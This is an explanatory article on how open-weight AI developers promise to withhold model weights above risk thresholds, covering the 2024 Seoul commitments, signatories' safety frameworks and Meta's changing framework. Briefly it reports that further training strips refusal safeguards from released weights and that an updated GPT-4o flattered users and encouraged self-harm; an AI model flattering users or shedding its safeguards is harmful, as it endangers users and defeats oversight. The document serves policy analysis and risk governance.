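# Promises by open-weight AI developers to withhold models above risk thresholds

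## What is a conditional promise to withhold a model's weights?

A conditional promise to withhold a model's weights is a public statement by an AI developer that it will not publish the weights if the model proves too dangerous. The promise matters most for companies that normally publish their weights. Some developers put it in a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. Others made it by signing a joint pledge, mainly the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024. The wording that states the promise, in either kind of document, is a withholding clause.

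### Open weights

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is useful. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Most of the best-known models stay on their makers' servers. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic send in questions, either directly or through an API (a connection that lets one program call another), and receive text but not the weights. An open-weight developer puts the weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for releases that also include the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers came with the data recipe that the standard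 definition of open source requires.

Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can study the model's internals, organisations with sensitive records can run it on their own premises, and speakers of small languages can adapt it without waiting for a company to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list these and other benefits in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

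A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer change or withdraw the copies people download. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not change or recall the copies. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

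Once the weights are released, the developer also cannot see what people do with the model, and it may be unable to trace a harmful use back to anyone even after the harm has come to light. A company that sells access can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

Releasing a model's weights also lets users avoid its filters. Companies commonly run a separate program alongside the model on their servers to read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish this program with the weights, but users can choose not to run it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that such add-ons still help against accidents and unsophisticated users, and that other developers can build them into products.

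Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals are part of the model, so they travel with the file. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. Researchers have tried to build in protections that would survive this, so far without much success. According to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a small amount of further training reverses these protections. Most users lack the skill or the motive to do this, but one capable group can alter a model and republish it for everyone else. Attackers may also be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

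Open developers do not dispute this. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add mitigations or revoke access after release. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models, explicitly describes release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer that wants to prevent misuse of an open model therefore has to do nearly all of that work before publication, and whether to publish is the last decision it fully controls.

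### Uplift, mitigation, residual risk and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. Suppose 10 of 100 amateurs can break into a practice network using a search engine, and 35 of 100 can do it using the model. The uplift is 25 percentage points. If all 100 could do it using the search engine, the uplift would be zero, no matter how good the model's advice was.

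A mitigation is a measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its outputs. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Suppose a model gives usable answers to 160 of 200 dangerous test questions before refusal training and to 6 afterwards. The 160 would go into the pre-mitigation rating, and the 6 into the estimate of residual risk. That estimate may be about right for a model on a company's own servers. But if the company publishes the weights and somebody retrains the model until it answers 150, the estimate was far too low. Tse and colleagues therefore treat residual risk for open weights as depending largely on whether safety training survives later modification, and they want developers to report such estimates with wider uncertainty.

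Some mitigations may last longer. For example, a developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has less to restore. Casper and colleagues report that several experiments of this kind sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, though one attempt, on gpt-oss, failed. Even when the method works, a user can still supply the missing information while using the model.

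Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. If a new model can guide an amateur through eight of the ten steps of a sabotage plan, and an open-weight model released last year can manage seven, the new release adds help with one more step, even if it helps much more than a search engine would.

The two ideas use different baselines, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, counts a catastrophic outcome as "net new" if people could not bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. OpenAI instead asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's test becomes easier to pass as the available open models become more capable, while Meta's baseline stays the same. People disagree about whether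 companies should be allowed to reason from marginal risk, partly because small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

### The six parts of a withholding clause

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for releasing advanced models openly. Each company therefore writes its own clause, and clauses that sound alike can commit companies to very different things. Six parts are worth looking for: which models the clause covers, what triggers it, how the company tests for the trigger, what the company must then do, who decides, and how the company can change or escape the promise. Meta's version 2 is a useful example because it has all six.

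A conditional promise may cover only some of a developer's models. Meta's framework applies to what the company calls Frontier AI, whether it releases the model openly or keeps it closed, and a model with minor modifications inherits the rating of the model it is based on. Tse and colleagues also consider only open models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the frontier. This limit is reasonable because people publish many small, harmless models, but somebody has to judge where the frontier lies, and the promise doesn't cover models that fall too far below it.

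The trigger is the finding that brings the clause into effect. Meta rates a model "high" if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is a described route to a catastrophe involving chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Its "critical" rating includes the narrower condition that deployment could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and no mitigation is possible in the planned setting. A trigger can also depend on residual risk or on marginal risk. The invented model that manages eight steps of ten might well trigger a clause about uplift over a search engine, but probably not one about marginal risk.

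How the company tests for the trigger determines whether the clause can ever take effect. Meta usually bases its rating on tests of the model without mitigations. It keeps no fixed set of tests because, it says, the science is young and the right tests change as models improve. A developer of open-weight models must also decide whether to test the model it will release or the one an attacker could make from it. Tse and colleagues argue for testing the attacker's version, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In malicious fine-tuning, a developer estimates what an attacker could achieve by further training its own model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it.

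The company's obligation may be to stop, wait, add mitigations or release the model to fewer people. Meta, for example, may deploy a model rated "high" risk only after it has put in place and validated enough mitigations to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Withholding can be temporary. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the danger of misuse and gave the model to vetted security partners first. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

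At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to withhold a model, and the board oversees compliance in general. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss tests. These people know the models better than any outsider could, but they work for the companies that want to release them.

Readers most often miss the last part. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and updates it as it sees fit. In version 1.1, from 2025, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in version 2 lacks those words and refers only to a table of measures, under which development can proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A company can therefore loosen a promise without breaking it, so a quotation from a framework means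 little without its version. Qualifiers can also weaken a promise. At the critical level, Meta also promises to protect the weights more tightly against theft, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Only some of the measures described as restraint are promises to withhold a model's weights. In the simplest case, the developer promises not to release the weights if the trigger occurs. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of wording for models in what they call the red zone, where the developer suspends or postpones release until it has re-evaluated the model.

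A promise to release a model only with mitigations, like Meta's for "high" models, still allows the company to publish the weights. This condition can be demanding for a model on a server, because the company controls the filters and can repair them. For open weights, how demanding it is depends on which mitigations the company counts. If the company counts only those that would survive an attacker's retraining, it may have none, and the promise becomes in practice a promise not to release. If it counts refusal training without considering whether an attacker could remove it, the condition is easy to meet and the public gains little from the promise.

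A licence binds the user instead of the developer, and it applies to weights that are already released. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the licence for Muse Spark Open, Meta's large open model of October 2026. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement before they can deploy the model. Such terms may deter a business with lawyers, but somebody planning a crime will ignore them, and courts have tested few of them.

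Finally, a company may keep a model closed because it earns more that way or does not want to help its rivals. This decision involves no risk threshold, and the company does not have to explain it. Outsiders cannot tell from the closure alone whether the reason was profit or safety. Before counting a closed model as a kept promise, one would want to see the company's rating of the model and a statement that it withheld the model because of the clause.

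### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models hold most of the top places among open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report. Z.AI's GLM models also belong in this leading group. The Western developers listed in the summary are Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection. Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, in July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), and Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on October 29 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). OpenAI and Google have also published open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, while selling access to closed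 ones. On one combined ranking, the leading open models match the scores of closed models two to five months later.

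## What did companies promise in Seoul in 2024?

Sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.AI (then called Zhipu), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, secured the voluntary pledge, and the UK government announced it in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The pledge is the closest thing open-weight developers have to a shared promise to withhold models.

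### What the signatories undertook to do

The text consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and some definitions. The policy database AGORA has a full copy from September 2024, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) lists one change since publication, the addition of signatories on February 7, 2025.

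In the preamble, each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which France held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Companies that already had such a framework did not need a new one.

In paragraph I, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph II requires each company to set out the threshold at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models are to it. The company must also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. Paragraph III covers mitigations, and paragraph IV covers what the company does when a model reaches a threshold. The remaining paragraphs cover improving these methods, assigning staff to them and reporting on them publicly.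 Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do more harm than good, and they must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

### The withholding clause

Under paragraph IV, a company must have a process that lets it further develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds through mitigations.

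This last sentence is a promise separate from the duty to write a policy, so it applies even to a signatory that never published a framework. But such a signatory usually has no published threshold either, so outsiders can't tell when the promise takes effect.

The text does not define "deploy" or use the terms "open source" or "open weights". It mentions model weights twice, both times as "unreleased" weights that companies should protect. The drafters evidently knew that companies release some weights, but they wrote no separate rule for it. In ordinary software usage, deploying a program means putting it into service, and a company can upload a file to Hugging Face without running any service. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists "development, deployment, and release" as separate things. A signatory that wanted to avoid the pledge could argue that it covers only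 the models the company runs for customers.

The promise not to deploy models above risk thresholds most likely covers publishing their weights, but only by inference. Paragraph I requires companies to consider the context in which they deploy a model, and open publication is one such context. Meta counts "open release" as a kind of deployment in version 2 of its framework. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced Meta's first framework, presented that framework as a guide to "model-release decisions" that fulfilled the company's Seoul commitment. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, both praised open source in the statements that the British government published with the pledge, and neither claimed an exemption. If "deploy" excluded publication, the promise would also require very little of a developer that mainly publishes weights.

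It is less clear whether refusal training counts as a mitigation when users can remove it by retraining the model. Paragraph I suggests that it should not count for much, since companies should consider how well mitigations work against "foreseeable use and misuse", and retraining is easy to foresee. But the pledge doesn't require companies to test for retraining, so a company that rates its model with the refusals intact can still claim to have complied.

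### Who sets the threshold

Each company sets its own risk thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and its thresholds should fit any international agreements that its government has joined. The definitions allow a company to base a threshold on the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other factors, so it can choose a threshold that a model would cross before refusal training but not after. The one general requirement is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

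Governments intended to supply something firmer. On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the European Union set themselves the aim of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. China was not among them. France then gave the next summit a broader agenda, with more emphasis on innovation and investment. The official programme left out any follow-up on the Seoul frameworks, as a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, points out. Participating organisations presented company frameworks in hotels around Paris instead, according to another RUSI piece, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

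*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the withholding clause as a strong commitment that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure. That seems too generous, because the company that wants to release the model also sets the risk threshold, measures how close the model is to it and decides whether the mitigations are good enough.

### Trailing models and changing science

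The pledge covers only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this excludes any open model that trails the best closed ones, so a developer that stays slightly behind could publish all its models without the clause applying. Yet a model that trails the best ones in 2026 may be far more capable than any that existed when the companies signed.

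The preamble also lets companies change their approaches to the pledge, which "may evolve" given "the evolving state of the science". The text identifies those approaches with paragraphs I to VIII, and the withholding clause is in paragraph IV. So on a literal reading, a company may rewrite even that clause, provided it still manages its risks effectively and publishes its reasons for the change.

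In February 2026, Anthropic similarly removed its promises to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It still promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it had a clear lead over its competitors. The company publicly explained the decision at length.

Other changes were harder to spot. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked the changes against each company's own account of them. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 substantive changes. For 252 of these (64%), readers could not tell from the account what had changed and in which direction, and for 118 of those 252, the account did not mention the kind of commitment involved. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters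 of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

The exact percentages are uncertain because language models helped classify the changes and no second person classified them independently. Two other models found a similar pattern in a sample. The Seoul text requires transparency and reasons but not an itemised list, so a vague changelog does not necessarily break the pledge. However, four revisions had no explanation at all, which is difficult to reconcile with the pledge.

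### Who signed and who published

Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies to the original sixteen. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

Fifteen of the twenty signatories have published the weights of at least one language model. The table gives an example for each, along with the date Zhu records for the company's first safety framework. A dash in the second column means the company normally keeps its language models closed.

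| Signatory | Example of open weights | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | February 9, 2025 |
| Anthropic | – | September 19, 2023 |
| Cohere | Command R | February 11, 2025 |
| Google | Gemma | May 17, 2024 |
| G42 | Jais | February 6, 2025 |
| IBM | Granite | None for severe risks |
| Inflection AI | – | None |
| Meta | Llama | February 3, 2025 |
| Microsoft | Phi | February 8, 2025 |
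| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | None |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X SEED | June 17, 2024 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | December 18, 2023 |
| Samsung Electronics | – | None for severe risks |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | None |
| xAI | Grok-1 | February 10, 2025 (draft) |
| Zhipu (now Z.AI) | GLM | None |
| Magic (added 2025) | – | July 2, 2024 |
| MiniMax (added 2025) | MiniMax-M2 | None |
| 01.AI (added 2025) | Yi | None |
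| Nvidia (added 2025) | Nemotron | February 17, 2025 |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework or a draft of one by the time the Paris summit closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, followed within a month. The other six published between February 3 and February 11, 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August. Among the later signatories, Magic had published its policy before joining, and Nvidia published its policy a week late.

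The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025 and found that ten had not fulfilled at least one part of the pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had published safety frameworks, and Mistral, which had not. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the same tracker's results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

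The number of companies with a framework has not risen since Nvidia published its own. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve in May 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also counted twelve that December in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Zhu's study covered the same twelve in September 2026.

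That leaves eight signatories, six of which publish open weights. METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu as having published no framework. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Zhipu has since co-written general guidance for open-weight developers, and Mistral has duties under EU law, but neither of these is the company framework they promised in Seoul.

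### How much the published frameworks contain

A withholding clause needs a threshold and a rule for acting on it, and some of the published frameworks lack one or the other. METR's December 2025 comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but only eight companies had both: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver might also qualify, because it had halting conditions and the Seoul text does not require thresholds based on capability. Even counting Naver, fewer than half of the twenty signatories had clearly written down both parts.

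The thresholds are often loosely defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check, and several measured risk relative to their competitors.

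Low scores from AI companies are unsurprising, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that adopted its peers' best existing practices would have scored 54%. The larger developers have since updated their frameworks, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

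### Weights in the smaller signatories' frameworks

Where these frameworks address model weights, they mostly focus on preventing theft. METR found such security measures in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's. None of the nine common elements METR lists covers the decision to publish weights. An open-weight developer also needs to prevent theft, but only until it releases the model.

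G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft both have security measures for model weights, capability thresholds, and conditions for halting deployment. If publishing a model counts as deploying it, those conditions should apply to their open models too. G42's thresholds cover biological threats and offensive cyber operations, and it has also committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether it follows its framework. Microsoft rates models from low to critical risk. The February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company expects to revise the document "significantly over time".

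xAI's June 2026 framework covers "release" by name, which would seem to include published weights. But the same version dropped a numerical limit. Until then, xAI had made deployment conditional on the model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Now the company judges whether each risk is acceptable, without that number.

Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* gives each model a risk score that determines who must approve its detailed risk assessment. An independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, must approve it at the highest score, and the head of the business unit must approve it one level down. METR found that the document includes measures for protecting weights and conditions for halting development, but no conditions for halting deployment. The score also depends partly on the model's intended use, which is awkward for an open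 model because whoever downloads it decides what to use it for. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with their weights, training data and recipes, according to Interfaze's copy of a Nemotron model card.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, also protects its weights, but METR found neither capability thresholds nor halting conditions in its framework. The framework covers risks including malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Naver's original framework had conditions for halting deployment but no measures for protecting weights. The company replaced it in July 2026.

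*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites IBM's "Trustworthy AI at Scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework" among corporate safety policies, but METR's tracker does not list IBM as having a framework for severe risks. TII has no framework and has not published the thresholds at which it would withhold a model. In Seoul, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models".

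## When does Meta's framework keep weights back?

Under the April 2026 version of its framework, Meta must withhold a model's weights if publishing them could substantially help bring about a catastrophe, unless it first reduces the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta rates a model according to how it plans to release it, so a model may be acceptable in Meta's own apps but not on Hugging Face. The wording was different in 2025 and may have changed again since April.

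### The versions

Meta published version 1.1, called the Frontier AI Framework, on February 3, 2025, to meet its Seoul commitment. It replaced that text on April 7, 2026 with version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In a post the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said the same standards covered open, API and closed models. The post didn't mention that version 2 had dropped the labels "Do not release" and "Stop development", a change recorded in the change log on the framework's last page.

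In October, Meta used a third name for its framework. It said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had evaluated the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta did not list those thresholds in the announcement or explain whether this was a new set of rules or a new name for version 2, so the version 2 rules described below may not be the ones it applied to that model.

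### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Both versions rate a model moderate, high or critical. The table compares what they require at the upper two levels.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Label at "high" | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Trigger for "high" | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
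| Duty at "high" | Reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only after validated mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Label at "critical" | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Trigger for "critical" | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
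| Duty at "critical" | Pause, investigate, and resume only after a lower rating or adequate mitigations | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy on the same terms as at "high" |
| Access to the model | A core research team at "high", a small number of experts at "critical" | "Heightened access controls", with no group specified |
| Who approves release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

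The rule for high-risk models is nearly the same in versions 1.1 and 2, though the new label sounds much weaker than "Do not release". Under version 1.1, Meta's next step was to reduce the model's risk to moderate, and it could then release the model. Meta described its thresholds in that version as restricting development or release "until risks can be mitigated". Under either version, Meta could train a high-risk model to refuse dangerous requests, judge the remaining risk to be moderate, and publish the model. Version 2 is slightly more demanding on paper because Meta must have "defined, implemented and validated" the mitigations before it deploys the model.

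The critical level changed more, although the old promise to stop development was weaker than it appeared. Meta would have paused development while it checked whether there was another barrier to the model enabling the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and rate the model again. Suppose a model could break into a power company's network but could not operate the equipment that causes a blackout. Meta could have added a scenario about operating the equipment, found that the model did not enable it, and given the model a lower rating. The promise to hold off development until Meta had identified adequate mitigations applied only if there were no further barriers.

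Version 2 contains two different conditions for continuing to develop a critical model. The table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not define an acceptable level there. Later, Meta says it will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This second condition is about as strict as the old one, but if the two conflicted, a company under time pressure would presumably follow the table.

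Meta did drop the explicit pause at this level, along with the limits on which employees may use a dangerous model. These measures matter when a model is dangerous while still inside the company, for instance because somebody might steal it.

Under Meta's framework, whether a model reaches the critical level depends on its risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the result can differ between an open and a closed release. If an open release would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta has no mitigation that works on open weights, the framework bars it from publishing them. But Meta could propose to sell access to the model on its own servers, where filters and account checks might make the same risk manageable. Often, then, the strictest result of proposing an open release is that Meta has to release the model closed, and it would lose much less from that than from shelving the model.

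### How far the trigger widened

According to Meta's change log, the company replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both high and critical ratings. The new standard is easier to meet, because Meta defines a model that substantially contributes to an outcome as "a material factor" in it, and one that uniquely enables the outcome as "an essential controlling factor".

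However, the change affects release decisions less than the log suggests. To be rated high under version 1.1, a model had to provide "significant uplift", which Meta explained as significantly better performance on the key tasks needed for a catastrophe. It did not have to uniquely enable anything. A model that lets a skilled criminal group finish an attack in a third of the usual time would probably have been rated high in 2025, and probably would be now, even if the group could have managed without it. The wider standard mostly affects the critical level, where risks during development now count even if the model is not essential to them.

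Some threat scenarios also became easier to meet. In 2025 the first cyber scenario described fully automated compromise of a patched corporate network with state-of-the-art protection. The Version 2 scenario requires the model to contribute substantially to compromising a network whose security is "typical for that class of environment". Many real networks are badly protected, so this is a much more realistic test. However, the new scenario also requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the old one did not.

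Meta also added loss of control over AI as a risk domain. It treats radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that operates drones or other machinery, as areas for further research. These research areas do not yet have thresholds that could stop a release.

### What Meta compares a model with

Version 1.1 covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not bring about with "existing tools and resources". Version 2 no longer counts general-purpose AI among those tools and resources.

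Suppose a rival publishes a model that can take over a typical hospital's network. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that this outcome was no longer net new, because anyone could download the rival's model. The framework would then not have counted the outcome against a Meta model of similar ability. Under the 2026 wording, Meta can no longer use another company's release this way, at least when it decides which outcomes the framework covers. This is one of the most useful changes in version 2, but Meta left it out of the change log.

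Other companies' models can still be part of the baseline later, when Meta measures what its own model adds. In the glossary of version 2, Meta defines an uplift study as one whose control group can use only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If a rival's open model already helps people nearly as much as Meta's does, such a study would show little uplift, and someone could reasonably conclude that Meta's model was not a material factor.

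The cyber scenarios have a similar problem. Several ask whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Meta defines Frontier AI as certain models "that we are developing for deployment", so, read literally, the comparison removes Meta's models and leaves everyone else's available. That may be careless drafting, but version 2 doesn't rule out reasoning from marginal risk as clearly as its "net new" test suggests. To interpret Meta's test results, a reader needs to know which tools the control group had.

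### Extra rules for open releases

Version 2 has two requirements that apply when Meta considers publishing weights or plans to let customers fine-tune a model through an API.

Meta must test the model after a form of malicious fine-tuning that it calls "domain-specific capability training". When testing agents, Meta also gives them suitable tools, software and a generous token budget. It may test the model together with other models, since an attacker could split a task between them.

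Mitigations must also be robust against realistic attackers. For a closed model, Meta considers people who have API access and try to trick the model with prompts. For open weights, it "would additionally consider" people who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. This rule is demanding if applied strictly, because retraining can remove refusals. However, Meta does not say how much retraining a mitigation must survive, and considering these attackers falls short of promising to withstand them. Meta may also consider the resources misuse requires, including whether an attacker has the computing power, materials or laboratory to carry it out.

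The principle of adjusting the tests to the release also applies beyond open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says the company took account of the agent software that API customers could build around that model. Version 2 requires Meta to update its report on a model launched in closed form if it later publishes the weights.

### A worked example: one model, two ratings

The cyber rule is the clearest case where the form of release can change the result. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, where the model must break into a single, lightly defended target to find hidden text. It measures pass@10, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model stays below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates its cyber-attack risk as moderate or lower and needs no harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category,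 Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and must not go ahead with that deployment until it has run the harder tests.

Take an invented model with these pass@10 scores:

| Category of simple challenge | As served to customers | After fine-tuning for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 70% | 80% |
| Cryptography | 61% | 66% |
| Reverse engineering | 48% | 57% |

Customers of Meta's apps cannot fine-tune the model, so the first column of scores applies to them. Every score in that column is below 75%, so this rule allows Meta to launch the model in its apps. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so the second column applies to an open release. The 80% score for web applications is enough to rate that release provisionally high and block it, even though the other two categories are well below 75%. The rule would also block an API that allowed fine-tuning.

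Meta then uses harder tests to decide whether the model gets a high rating, looking for reliable success on realistic challenges. One example is taking over a corporate network of many machines from start to finish without setting off any alarm. Another is a working demonstration that an AI agent can exploit a critical flaw in popular software. If the fine-tuned model fails all of these tests, its rating returns to moderate and Meta may publish the weights, even if the model is good at simple hacking.

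If the model succeeds, the rating stays high, and Meta needs mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate. Several of those it lists for cyber risk (filters, rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity checks and logs) don't work on a copy running on somebody else's computer. Meta also says it will consider giving such a model first to defenders such as major software providers. In practice, a confirmed high rating for cyber risk should lead Meta to withhold the weights unless it can show that refusal training or some other built-in protection survives retraining.

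A modest gain in reliability can move a model across the 75% line. If all the web challenges were equally hard, a pass@10 of 70% would mean that the model solved a challenge on about 11% of single attempts, since 1 − 0.887¹⁰ is about 0.70. A pass@10 of 80% would mean about 15%. The result also depends on the number of attempts. Under the same assumption, the unmodified model would succeed on 91% of challenges (1 − 0.3²) with twenty attempts instead of ten, and someone running a downloaded copy can try as often as they can afford.

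The result also depends on how well Meta fine-tunes the model. If its team had used less data or worse methods and reached only 74%, the open release would have been rated moderate without any harder test. Version 2 doesn't specify a minimum effort. Outsiders therefore need to know how Meta fine-tuned a model, as well as its score, to judge whether it really stayed under the threshold.

### What the biological refusal scores can show

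For chemical and biological risks, Meta compares the model with domain experts where it can, and judges whether the model removes an obstacle that currently stops people from making a weapon. It has no single capability score like the 75% in the cyber rule. If Meta rates the model's risk as high before mitigations, it promises not to deploy the model externally without strong additional evidence that the mitigated model's risk is moderate or lower and that the model can resist attacks.

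The framework gives an example of what such evidence should include. On BioTIER, a refusal test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. When attacked with methods from a "typical adversarial attack portfolio", it must still do so at least 40% of the time. Meta may raise these figures when a model or its deployment is riskier. Open release would seem an obvious case, but Meta does not give a higher figure for it.

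These limits are fairly lenient. A model could give unsafe answers to 100 of 500 dangerous questions in ordinary use, and to 300 under attack, and still pass. The percentages also don't show which questions the model answered, so one that refused the easy questions but answered the few that matter most could pass too. This is presumably why Meta says it also considers which topics are most likely to cause real harm.

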